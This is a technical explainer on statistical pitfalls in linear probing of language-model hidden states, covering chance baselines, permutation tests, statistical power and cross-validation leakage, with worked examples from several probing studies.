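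Sampling noise complicates the test, since two class means estimated from a finite sample almost always differ. In a table the size of Kazei's, with 147 positives, 402 negatives and 2,048 standardised numbers per row, unrelated labels would give an expected squared distance of 2,048 × (1/147 + 1/402) ≈ 19 between the class means, so they would still be about 4.4 apart on average. One remedy is to hold the preprocessing fixed, estimate the difference between the class means separately on two halves of the data, and take the dot product of the two estimates. Their independent errors cancel on average, so the expected dot product is the squared length of the true difference, which is zero if the true means are equal. Hai and Li use a cross-fitted estimate of the separation because sampling noise makes the ordinary estimate grow with the number of dimensions.

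A linear probe can classify accurately even when the class means are equal and it therefore cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant prediction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) equalise the class means of word vectors by projecting out the direction of Δ, and point out that outliers can defeat the method. In a simple example, 90% of the positives are at +1 and 10% at −9, while 90% of the negatives are at −1 and 10% at +9. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the examples correctly, and the AUROC is 0.81. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because the few distant examples add so much to the loss that its best weight is zero.

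Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose projecting along the line between the classes' Tukey medians, central points that are much less affected by outliers. This guarantees that any linear classifier will misclassify at least about n/(d+1) of n points in d dimensions, but with 1,000 examples per class and 2,048 dimensions, that is only one error. They recommend the simpler projection in practice. In their gender experiments, one projection was enough, while an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and projects it out needed 10 to 15.

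Differences in spread can also survive. If two classes have the same mean, but the standard deviation is 10 among the positives and 1 among the negatives, a threshold 2 above the mean has a balanced accuracy of 70%, although the AUROC is 0.5. This can happen after within-task centring of one-class tasks, because centring sets each task's mean to zero but leaves its spread unchanged. Non-linear classifiers can exploit such differences more fully. After Haghighatkhah and colleagues equalised the class means in their word vectors, a non-linear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy. Equal means make the classes identical only if they are Gaussian with the same covariance, and then no classifier can tell them apart.

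## How well a probe scores when there is nothing to find

When the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states, a linear probe has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but a real experiment almost never returns exactly 0.5. The score depends on which examples are in the test set, and it goes up if the researcher tries several layers and reports the best. The null distribution is the spread of scores that a procedure gives when labels and activations are unrelated, and it tells the researcher how high a score must be to count as evidence. A score can also be far above chance for a dull reason, for instance because the probe detects the length of the prompt. Researchers therefore use several baselines:

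| Baseline | How to compute it | What a clearly higher probe score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always give the more common answer | The class proportions explain the accuracy |
| Shuffled labels | Permute the labels and rerun the whole procedure | Luck, overfitting or the choice of layer explains the score |
| Random directions | Score the hidden states along directions drawn at random | Almost any direction would separate the classes |
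| Control task | Train the same probe on random labels tied to a recurring item, such as a word | The probe has merely memorised a label for each item |
| Untrained model | Train the same probe on a network with random weights | The signal is in the input and passes through any such network |
| Surface features | Train a classifier on prompt length, word counts and the like | These features alone explain the score |

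The size of the majority class affects the chance baseline only for plain accuracy. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), whose classes are in a ratio of 42 to 58, reports balanced accuracy instead.

### The spread of chance scores

Suppose a researcher trains a probe and then scores a separate test set with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, every way of assigning the labels to the scores is equally likely. The AUROC then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of

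√( (n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋) )

The AUROC depends only on ranks, so the formula for its standard deviation is exact for any distribution of scores without ties. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the standard deviation is √(101/30,000) = 0.058. About one in 20 probes unrelated to the labels will score above 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.058 = 0.595. If only 10 of the 100 examples are positive, the standard deviation rises to 0.097 and the threshold to 0.66.

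A researcher who tests all 32 layers of a model has 32 chances to get a lucky score. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 examples per class and nothing to find, the best layer would have an average AUROC of 0.62 and would exceed 0.67 in one experiment out of 20. The probability that at least one layer passes the single-layer threshold of 0.595 would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

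Real layers are not independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives from the layer before. If the chance scores of any two layers had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 32 would average 0.56. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* reports chance scores for four models and four styles of medical question. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layers averaged 0.557 and one reached 0.622. A best-layer score from real labels should be compared with these best-layer figures. The real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, so the finding still holds, but a best-layer score of 0.60 would have been little evidence that the probe had found anything.

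The bias can be much smaller when the signal is strong. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed 12 layers per model and compared the peak accuracy with the accuracy at a layer chosen on other folds. The peak was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches a larger set of 1,089 candidate locations in the model. In the example with 50 examples per class, the best of 1,089 independent chance scores would average 0.69. The study chooses locations on three prompt templates and scores them on a fourth. It also chooses them on half of the data and scores them on the other half. Its headline numbers are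 these held-out scores.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures the null distribution directly:

1. Shuffle the labels among the examples.
2. Rerun every step that uses labels, including training, tuning the penalty and choosing the layer.
3. Record the score that the study would have reported.
4. Repeat B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

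The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible permutations, so p cannot be zero. With 20 shuffles, as in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which requires the real score to beat all 20. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses 200 shuffles per layer. Its probe could fit any labels perfectly because it had only 100 examples with 8,192 numbers each. The shuffles show how the same pipeline scores on held-out data after fitting shuffled labels.

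Testing each layer separately requires many more shuffles. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so for 32 layers it lowers 0.05 to 0.0016. A p-value that low requires at least 639 shuffles. A researcher can instead record the highest score over all layers in each shuffle and compare the highest score from the unshuffled data with those maxima. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this method for similarity scores between models and traces it to Westfall and Young (1993).

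Each shuffle must apply the same permutation to all layers. Separate permutations would remove the correlation between the layers' chance scores and make the maxima too high. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) also uses the same permutation for all layers, because it counts a signal as present only when five adjacent layers all exceed their thresholds. The probability of such a run by chance depends on how strongly neighbouring layers are correlated.

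Step 2 takes the most computation, and some studies skip it by shuffling the labels while keeping the fitted scores. This shortcut is valid for a single test set that played no part in training, where it reproduces the formula above. With cross-validated scores, it is invalid because it leaves out the variation that comes from training on different labels. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) lists this shortcut among its limitations, along with choosing layers without a separate holdout, and therefore makes no significance claims.

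*Excess Separability* (2026) avoids most of the computation by using ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty. For a fixed penalty, its predictions are a fixed matrix times the vector of labels. The researcher computes the matrix once per layer and set of folds, and each shuffle of the labels then takes one multiplication, a shortcut that logistic regression doesn't allow. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers would take seconds on a laptop.

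The researcher also has to decide which labels to shuffle together. Suppose one task has 90% positives and another 10%. Shuffling all labels together gives both tasks about 50% positives, so a probe that detects only which task an example comes from will easily beat the shuffled scores. Shuffling within each task preserves the proportions, so that probe scores just as well on shuffled labels as on real ones. *One Mistake, Three Layers* shuffles within each protein in its data, and *Learning to Read Out* shuffles among tokens of similar frequency, length and type.

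Ordinary shuffling cannot detect this kind of confound, because it also breaks the link between the labels and prompt length, topic or wording. A probe that detects only prompt length would therefore fall to chance too. Two papers draw conclusions from shuffling that do not follow for this reason. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes for a three-way question were 69% to 91% accurate across 13 models, and shuffling the labels lowered the average to 33.2%. The paper takes the drop as evidence that the probes depend on meaningful labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* likewise concludes from its shuffles that its probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure.

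### What cross-validation does to the null

In cross-validation, researchers often pool the scores from all test folds and compute one AUROC. The formula for the standard deviation is then no longer exact, because the probe that scores one fold was trained on the labels of the others. Hai and Li measured this effect by running their whole procedure (logistic regression with C = 1 and grouped five-fold cross-validation, repeated with five random seeds) on datasets of pure noise, using 1,000 datasets for most settings and 400 for those with 768 dimensions. The average AUROC stayed within 0.007 of 0.5, but the standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value.

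They then counted how often three versions of the test reported a signal at a nominal 5% level:

| Standard deviation assumed by the test | False positives |
|---|---|
| Formula divided by √5 | 22–37% |
| Formula | 7–11% |
| Formula times 1.4 | 2–4% |

An earlier version of their analysis divided the standard deviation by √5, which treats the five seeds as five independent experiments. However, the seeds only divide the same examples into folds in different ways, so averaging over them reduces the variation due to the split but not the variation due to the choice of examples. Dividing by √5 lowers the threshold from 1.645 standard deviations to 0.74, which a normal variable exceeds 23% of the time. The extra spread from cross-validation raises this to about 27%.

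The 37% figure comes from a setting that Hai and Li deliberately broke by drawing more sentences than they had, which put duplicates in the dataset. The rate was at most 32% in the other settings. With duplicates, the spread was 1.92 times the formula's value, and even the corrected test had 12% false positives. The other two rows of the table exclude this setting.

Hai and Li chose the factor of 1.4 to cover the largest spread they had measured in the intact settings, with some margin. For 50 examples per class, it raises the threshold from 0.595 to 0.634. The right factor may differ for another pipeline, and a permutation test that reruns the whole procedure makes it unnecessary. The factor also does not correct for multiple comparisons. In a family of 24 noise tests, the probability of at least one false positive was 83% to 95% without the factor, and 3% or less when Hai and Li combined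 it with a Bonferroni correction.

The separation s needs even more care than the AUROC. With 300 examples, 768 dimensions and a true separation of 0, the ordinary plug-in estimate was 3.24. Under the Gaussian formula this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99, for classes that do not differ at all. The cross-fitted estimate, which takes the class difference from two separate halves of the data, A and B,

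s² ≈ Δ_Aᵀ Σ_A⁻¹ Δ_B

gave 0.50 when averaged over four random splits. Part of the remaining error comes from the square root, since an error of only 0.25 in s² becomes an error of 0.5 in s.

Hai and Li also scored the same data with random folds and with grouped folds, which keep all sentences with the same context together. The gap between the two scores is an easy way to measure leakage, and here random folds raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. Hai and Li attribute the small difference to their design, in which every context appears with both classes and with neutral wording, so recognising a context does not help predict the label. They still recommend grouped folds for ordinary text, where the inflation can be much larger, as the errors in the next section show.

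### Random directions

The AUROCs of a probe direction w and its opposite −w add up to 1. The average AUROC over all random directions is therefore 0.5 even if the classes are perfectly separable, so only the spread around 0.5 is informative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) drew random directions at every layer of six models and used them to separate test-like prompts from real user requests. The scores formed narrow bands around 0.5, while the trained probes reached 0.7 or more.

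In high dimensions, a random direction normally scores near chance even when the signal is strong. For example, with 2,048 dimensions, a within-class standard deviation of 1 in each, and class means 4 apart, the best probe is 97.7% accurate. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means, so its accuracy averages only 51.4%, even when the researcher flips its answers whenever most of them are wrong.

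*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* examines contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains a probe without labels on contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two versions of a question, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The paper reports that random linear probes, without any training, averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

The scoring method is part of the explanation. The CCS training objective gives the same value to a probe that gets everything right and one that gets everything wrong, so the evaluation swaps all the answers when accuracy is below 50%, and no probe can score lower than that. On unrelated labels, swapping raises the average only to about 54% with 100 test examples, and by less with more examples.

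The rest must come from the geometry of the hidden states. Along a random direction in many dimensions, the distance between the class means is typically ‖Δ‖/√d and the within-class standard deviation about √(tr Σ/d), where tr Σ is the total within-class variance. The dimension d cancels. If the variance is spread over many directions and the threshold is halfway between the class means, the average accuracy after swapping is

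½ + (1/π) arctan( ‖Δ‖ / (2√(tr Σ)) )

This equals 75% when the length of the class difference, ‖Δ‖, is twice √(tr Σ), the typical distance of an example from its class mean. Contrast pairs may come close to this because comparing two versions of the same question cancels much of the variation in topic and wording.

The post recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. In a reply, one of the CCS developers agreed that the result was interesting but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. The developer pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still cuts errors fivefold.

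### Control tasks and untrained models

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses the problem of probes that learn a task themselves instead of reading it from the hidden states. In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, the paper's main example, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout the data. The language model cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

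Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is too unlike natural language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for such a task memorises the words and guesses the most common tag for new ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported that its own method was about 94% accurate on the real task and 74.48% accurate on the control task. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the hidden states contribute nothing to the control task, since they encode which word is present and a model needs only that information to memorise the tags.

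For yes/no questions about whole prompts, a control task must assign its random labels to something that recurs across examples, because giving each distinct prompt its own random label amounts to shuffling the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a hidden state's position in the model's chain of reasoning as the recurring feature. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state into another run recovers the right answer, which happens more often for early positions. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to test how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the within-position control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other, so they detect more than position.

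A probe can also score above chance on an untrained model, because the hidden states of a transformer with random weights still depend on the words in the input. A probe on the average of these states over a sentence can work much like a classifier on word counts, and may score well above 50% on sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore trained sentiment probes on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of it with fresh random weights. The relevant result is how far the trained model's score exceeds those of the copies, because the input alone explains the rest. In a second experiment, on spatial information, the trained model's final layers did score above the random copies, by about 25 standard deviations.

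### Surface features

A classifier that uses only the text is often the strictest baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to tell ten emotions apart. The probe at the selected layer was 63.6% accurate, compared with 10.0% for guessing and 10.6% for shuffled labels. It was only 9 points more accurate than a classifier on weighted word counts, which reached 54.6%. A probe on the model's input embeddings reached 54.5%.

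Simplified inputs give a chance baseline only if the simplification removes the label information. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compresses the hidden states to 64 random combinations of their numbers, and notes that these still carry label information. A high score on them shows that the signal survives compression, but doesn't measure how well a probe would score by chance.

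*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for a probe separating evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Among the baselines, random directions at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The researchers picked the best of 80 layers on the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably somewhat too high, although layer selection is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.2. They did not report a classifier based on the words of the prompts, which could have been a stronger baseline than either count.

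In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether a probe can predict, before a model writes any code, whether that code will pass its tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 40.1% of the 444 programming problems on its first attempt. Di Cicco took the hidden state at the last prompt token from each of the top eight layers, and chose the layer and the penalty by nested cross-validation over 50 random splits.

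| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.881 |
| Hidden states with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |

Di Cicco regressed out length by fitting a straight line on the training data to predict each of the 2,560 numbers from the prompt length, then subtracting the predictions. More flexible models trained on length alone scored no higher than 0.657, so the baseline was not weak merely because it was linear.

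Prompt length therefore explains little of the probe's score, but other properties of the problems could still explain much of it. The dataset mixes easy, medium and hard problems, and a classifier trained on their wording might predict success quite well, as one did for Kazei's refusals.

Di Cicco's intervals, such as ±0.008 for the hidden states, are probably too narrow because they come from 50 splits of the same 444 problems. Hai and Li's simulations show why repeated splits are not independent evidence. The conclusion that the probe beats chance still holds. With 178 solved and 266 unsolved problems, the formula gives a null standard deviation of 0.028, or 0.039 after multiplying by 1.4, and the probe's score exceeds 0.5 by almost ten times the larger value.

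### When a score near chance means too few data

A low score can also mislead. Hai and Li probed six language models for gender, race, religion and age, using sentences such as "The man works as a doctor". When every sentence contained a demographic marker, the AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. They then built datasets of 300 sentences in which only 30% contained a marker, and gave the neutral sentences random labels. The AUROC for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

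Most of the drop is unavoidable. Draw one positive and one negative sentence at random. Both contain a marker in 9% of cases, and the probe ranks them correctly. Exactly one does in 42% of cases, and the probe is right again, because neutral sentences score between the two marked groups. In the remaining 49% neither sentence has a marker and the ranking is a coin toss. The best possible AUROC is therefore

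0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755

and no classifier can beat it, however clearly the model represents the attribute. Hai and Li attribute the remaining gap of 0.03 to 0.08 to the limited training data.

With fewer markers and fewer sentences, such a signal disappears into the noise. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a signal that is really there. For a test with 5% false positives, 80% power and equally common classes, the number of test examples needed is about

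n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / ( 3 (AUROC − 0.5)² )

where AUROC is the value the trained probe would have on unlimited test data. A pooled cross-validated score needs 1.4² = 1.96 times as many:

| True AUROC | One separate test set | Pooled cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 52 | 101 |
| 0.60 | 206 | 404 |
| 0.55 | 824 | 1,616 |

A study with 100 examples will therefore usually miss a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60. Scarce training data also lower the true AUROC, which makes a miss more likely. Hai and Li found in simulations that trained probes could detect the signal only when the share of marked texts was 2 to 2.5 times higher than their theory predicts for an ideal probe. They calculate that even an ideal probe with very well separated classes cannot detect markers in a set of 300 texts if fewer than about 5% of the texts contain them. They recommend that auditors call a null result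 below this limit "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

Di Cicco's study, for example, was also meant to test whether the hidden states change in a characteristic way when the model repairs its own failed code. Of the 266 problems that the model failed at first, it solved only 14 at the next attempt. With 14 positives and 252 negatives, a cross-validated probe would need a true AUROC of about 0.78 to have an 80% chance of detecting a signal. It would also have to learn its direction in 2,560 dimensions from only 14 successes. Di Cicco therefore draws no conclusion about whether the signal exists.

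## Reported errors in cross-validation

Cross-validation estimates how well a probe will do on new examples. The estimate is sound only if the training folds contain no information about the labels in the test fold. Researchers have reported several errors that violate this condition. Some raise the score, but others lower it to far below 50%.

### Pairs with opposite labels

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, studied whether a language model that breaks a passage into single claims sometimes replaces what the passage says with what it remembers. Yen trained probes on 852 hidden states to distinguish the two versions of each example in NQ-Swap, a question-answering dataset. In one version the passage contains the original answer, and in the other a different name of the same type replaces it, so the passage conflicts with the model's memory.

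Yen first split the rows at random, which often put one version of an example in the training set and the other in the test set. Held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. It rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions of each example in the same set.

The two versions share a question and almost all of a passage, so their hidden states are nearly the same, but their labels are opposite. Suppose that a training row h has the label y (+1 or −1) and that its partner h′ is in the test set with the label −y. Suppose also that the two differ only by the class difference, so that h′ = h − yΔ. A probe with more dimensions than examples can fit its training labels exactly, which means that w·h + b = y. The partner's score is then

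w·h′ + b = y(1 − w·Δ)

The probe classifies the partner correctly only if the partner's score has the sign of −y, which requires w·Δ to be greater than 1. If a layer has no class difference, the partner's score is y, so the probe is always wrong. At layers where the class difference is easy to read, w·Δ is close to 2 (the distance from +1 to −1), and the leak has little effect.

Yen's results fit this account. The leak more than halved the accuracy at layer 8, where the signal is weak. Layer 20 has the highest accuracy with both splits, about 0.88 with the corrected one. If a fifth of the rows were in the test set, about four in five test rows would have had their partner in training. An accuracy of 0.244 would then mean that the probe got only about one in six of those rows right.

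A score below chance can also have other causes. Yen tested the finished probe on claims from a different dataset, so no pair could be divided between the training and test data. The probe's AUROC was 0.22 at layer 8 and 0.18 at layer 11. Random directions gave AUROCs across the same range, so these low scores are not evidence of a reversed signal.

The same leak can occur with true and false statements. The widely used "cities" dataset has about 1,500 statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", and a companion dataset has the negation of each one. A researcher trained probes on the hidden states of a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, using a random 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. Some accuracies were below 50%. The hidden states of such a model should differ little or not at all between true and false statements, and about four fifths of the test statements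 had their negation in the training set with the opposite label.

The researcher gave a slightly different explanation, which was that because the full set is balanced, any imbalance in the training set leaves the opposite imbalance in the test set. Suppose that ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If the training set happens to contain all five true ones and three false ones, the test set contains the other two false ones, and a probe that has learned to classify statements about India as true will get both wrong.

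Keeping each statement with its negation solves both problems, because each pair has one true and one false statement about the same city and country. Another suggestion was to draw the training and test sets independently, with replacement. This removes the opposite imbalance, but some statements appear in both sets with the same label, which raises the score.

### Leave-one-out with balanced classes

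In leave-one-out cross-validation, each test fold is a single example. If a dataset has 50 positives and 50 negatives, leaving out a positive leaves 49 positives and 50 negatives, so a rule that always predicts the more common training class predicts "negative" and is wrong. Leaving out a negative makes the rule predict "positive", which is also wrong. The rule scores 0%, although it would be right half the time on new examples.

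A logistic regression with a very strong penalty behaves much like this. Its weights are close to zero, so its score is almost entirely the intercept, log(n₊/n₋). The intercept is log(49/50) = −0.02 when a positive is left out and +0.02 when a negative is left out. If the researcher pools the scores, every negative ranks above every positive and the AUROC is again 0. With a weaker penalty, random variation in w·h hides most of this shift. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected AUROC is 0.48.

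The difference-of-means probe, which assigns each example to the class with the nearer mean, has a further problem in high dimensions. When the labels are unrelated to the hidden states, the class means differ from the overall mean only by noise. Holding out an example makes its class's mean noisier, so that mean tends to lie slightly further from the overall mean, and the probe tends to assign the held-out example to the other class. With 2,048 independent dimensions of equal variance, the expected accuracy is about 48% with 50 examples per class and about 30% with 10. The effect is smaller in real hidden states because their variances are very unequal.

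Leaving out one example of each class at a time keeps the training classes equal in size, which removes the bias caused by unequal classes. With more data, stratified folds do the same.

### Near-copies with the same label

A probe can score well by memorising its training set if the test examples have near-copies there with the same labels. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The probes had to tell which variant a hidden state came from. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more variants on random subsets of data unrelated to the distinction between correct and wrong answers. Probes should have performed at chance on this control, but their AUROC in stratified cross-validation was close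 to 1.0.

Zolfaghari traced the problem to duplicates. The study averages the hidden states over all tokens of a text, and short or formulaic responses can have identical or nearly identical averages. If a probe has fitted the label of a training vector, it gives an identical test vector the same label. Zolfaghari compared the vectors bit by bit and checked whether matching ones were in different folds. The fix was to give all duplicates in a cluster the same group number and use grouped folds.

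After the repair, the control's AUROC was still between 0.99 and 1.00 from the first layer on in all five models, so the duplicates were a real leak but cannot explain the high score. The mistake was to assume that the control contained no signal, because fine-tuning detectably changes the hidden states whatever the data. The main probe, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, could be detecting a similar change. The two directions are mostly distinct, with an average cosine below 0.05, but removing the control's direction still raised the main probe's log-loss by 4% to 23%.

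Neighbouring tokens of a text are near-copies too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), language models read long sequences from random processes that move between unobserved states. A linear probe predicted the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. This is regression, so the score is R², the share of the variance that the probe explains. The processes change slowly, and a random split therefore puts each test position between training positions with almost the same target. The study repeated the evaluation with two other splits:

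| Split | Median R² over 240 combinations of model and process | R² for Qwen3.5-9B on one process |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.986 | 0.88 |
| Train on the first fifth, test on the rest | 0.970 | 0.64 |
| Train on one sequence, test on another | 0.976 | 0.74 |

The median barely changed, but the single case in the last column dropped considerably. With either of the other splits, the best R² for this process falls steadily as one of its parameters increases, but the random split hid this trend.

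Grouping related examples in the same fold sometimes changes accuracy very little. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step of a model's written reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. One question could supply up to 15 examples, but keeping them in the same fold changed the accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Examples from the same question can have different labels, so recognising the question probably does little to help a probe predict the label.

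### Preprocessing before the split

Many researchers centre or standardise the whole dataset, or apply PCA to it, before dividing it into folds. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, show that this can bias the cross-validation estimate even though these steps do not use the labels. They quote a standard statistics textbook to the contrary. They also checked 20 articles in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions and found that at least seven had preprocessed all the data first, one of them with PCA.

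If the researcher computes a transformation from the training and test examples together, it adapts to the test examples but not to the new examples that the probe will meet later. The bias is

bias = E[ error on the test examples − error on new examples ]

and it can have either sign.

In one reported case, cross-validation makes the model look worse than it is. The researcher selects the features with the highest variance over all examples, including the test examples, and then fits a linear regression. A feature is more likely to be selected if the test examples have extreme values on it, so the errors on these examples are larger than they would be on new ones. In a simplified version with one selected feature and one test example, the bias goes to zero as the number of training examples n grows. If n stays fixed and the number of features p grows, the bias increases roughly as p/n.

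In another case, cross-validation underestimates the model's error. The data fall into 20 equally common categories whose mean responses have variance 1, and there is no noise. The researcher merges all categories that appear at most once in the whole dataset into a "rare" group, predicts 0 for that group, and otherwise predicts the category's mean. Suppose there are 20 training examples and one test example. The test example counts towards its own category, so that category is rare only if no training example belongs to it, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. A new example's category is rare if it appears at most once among all 21 examples, which has a probability of 0.72. These probabilities are also the mean squared errors, so the cross-validation estimate is half the true error. Moscovich and Rosset found that more noise or a larger test set can make cross-validation overestimate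 the error instead.

For probes, the risk of bias depends on the preprocessing step. Subtracting a mean computed on all the data causes no bias if the probe has an unpenalised intercept, because centring does not change such a probe's scores. Standard deviations computed on all the data do affect the fit, through the penalty, but with 549 examples their typical error is only about 3%, and including one test fold changes them very little.

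Computing principal components on the whole dataset carries more risk. Moscovich and Rosset, who did not test PCA themselves, cite a gene expression study by Hornung and colleagues in which this made the cross-validated errors too low. The components fit the test examples better than they would fit new ones because the test examples help to determine them. In an extreme case, a researcher with 549 examples in 2,048 dimensions keeps every component. Components from the whole dataset then reproduce each test example exactly. If the data are noise of equal variance in all directions, components from 439 training examples capture only 21% of the squared length of a new example. The top few components are much more stable when their variances are clearly larger than the rest, because hundreds of examples determine them.

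When components are removed, fitting PCA on all the data can bias the cross-validation score upward or downward. If a direction varies strongly only among the test examples, PCA on all the data may remove it, whereas PCA on the training folds would leave it in. Removing it makes the score too high if the direction is nuisance variation, and too low if it contains part of the class difference.

If each label is set by an independent, fair coin toss, a probe's expected accuracy is 50% after any preprocessing that does not use the labels, because the test labels are unrelated to the hidden states and the training labels. This guarantee fails when labels depend on each other, as they do in paired designs.

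For example, suppose a researcher treats each pair as its own task and subtracts its mean before splitting the rows at random. The two members become x and −x. If the probe fits the training member exactly, then w·x + b = y, and the test member's score is

−w·x + b = −y + 2b

When the training set has about as many positives as negatives, b is close to zero and this score has the correct sign. The probe therefore gets every such row right, even if the positive member of each pair was chosen by coin toss. Without the centring, it would get nearly all of them wrong, for the same reason as Yen's probe. Splitting by pair corrects both errors. In a larger task, each example has less influence on the task's mean, so the leak is weaker.

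The general fix is to fit every preprocessing step on the training folds and apply it unchanged to the test fold, as Kazei's pipeline does. This adds little work, and common software packages can do it automatically. It matters most when there are few examples and many dimensions, as is usual with hidden states.

### Choosing settings on the test folds

A researcher who removes components has to choose a layer, a penalty and the number of components k. Reporting the best cross-validated score would overstate the result, so the choice calls for nested cross-validation. With grouped folds, the procedure is:

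1. Divide the groups of related examples into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the groups in the other four into five inner folds.
3. For each layer, penalty and k, fit the means, components and weights on four inner folds and score the fifth. Repeat for each inner fold and average.
4. Refit the best combination on all the outer training data and score the outer fold once.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average their scores.

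With 29 layers, four penalties and five values of k, the search covers 580 combinations and requires training 5 × (5 × 580 + 1) = 14,505 probes. PCA needs to run only once per layer and training set, since all values of k can use the same result. The best combination may differ between outer folds, so the average across them describes the selection procedure rather than any single probe.

The inner folds need the same grouping as the outer ones. If related examples are split only between inner folds, the final score is still valid, but the procedure may choose poor settings. Memorising training examples raises the inner score if their copies in the validation fold have the same label, which favours a weak regularisation penalty, but lowers it if the related examples have opposite labels, which favours a strong one.

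The layer with the highest accuracy on one dataset may be a poor choice for another. With pairs kept together, Yen's probes had a mean held-out accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Yen then used the probes to separate claims where the model had restored a passage's original year from claims where it had copied an altered year. The AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

### Errors that no split reveals

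Some errors affect the data before any split. Many language models expect a special token at the start of the input. A chat template, which formats a conversation for the model, may insert this token, and the tokenizer then adds another. Yen found this error in the data for Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the duplicated token, the probe had an AUROC of 0.534 (interval 0.48 to 0.59), which looks like a null result. Correcting the input changed both the selected layer and the AUROC. Yen does not interpret the corrected score, because there were no random directions to compare it with. Printing the tokens of a few prompts before storing any hidden states is enough to catch the error.

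Faulty labels can also inflate a probe's accuracy. Jia and Mu first labelled their examples with keyword rules, which counted words such as "wait" and "actually" as signs of self-correction. Some of the errors they had inserted contained these words, so the label depended partly on the type of error. Their probe reached 99.9% accuracy on the three classes. After a language model relabelled the examples, the same kind of probe on the same hidden states reached 75.0%. Keeping each question in one fold would not have revealed this problem, because the rules made the same mistakes on every question.

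### Folds for each data structure

The right groups depend on how the examples are related and on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Data structure | Keep in the same fold |
|---|---|
| Pairs | Both members of each pair |
| Duplicates | All members of each cluster of identical or nearly identical vectors |
| Templates, to test new content | All versions of the same item |
| Templates, to test new wording | All examples from the same template |
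| Several tokens per text | All tokens of the same text |
| Several tasks, to test new examples | Related examples, with every task in every fold |
| Several tasks, to test a new task | The whole task |

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* splits its templates strictly. Its written scenarios have eight types of setting, such as a company or a laboratory, and each test fold holds out all the templates for one type. It runs the Chinese and English versions separately, so a translation of a test prompt never appears in the training set.

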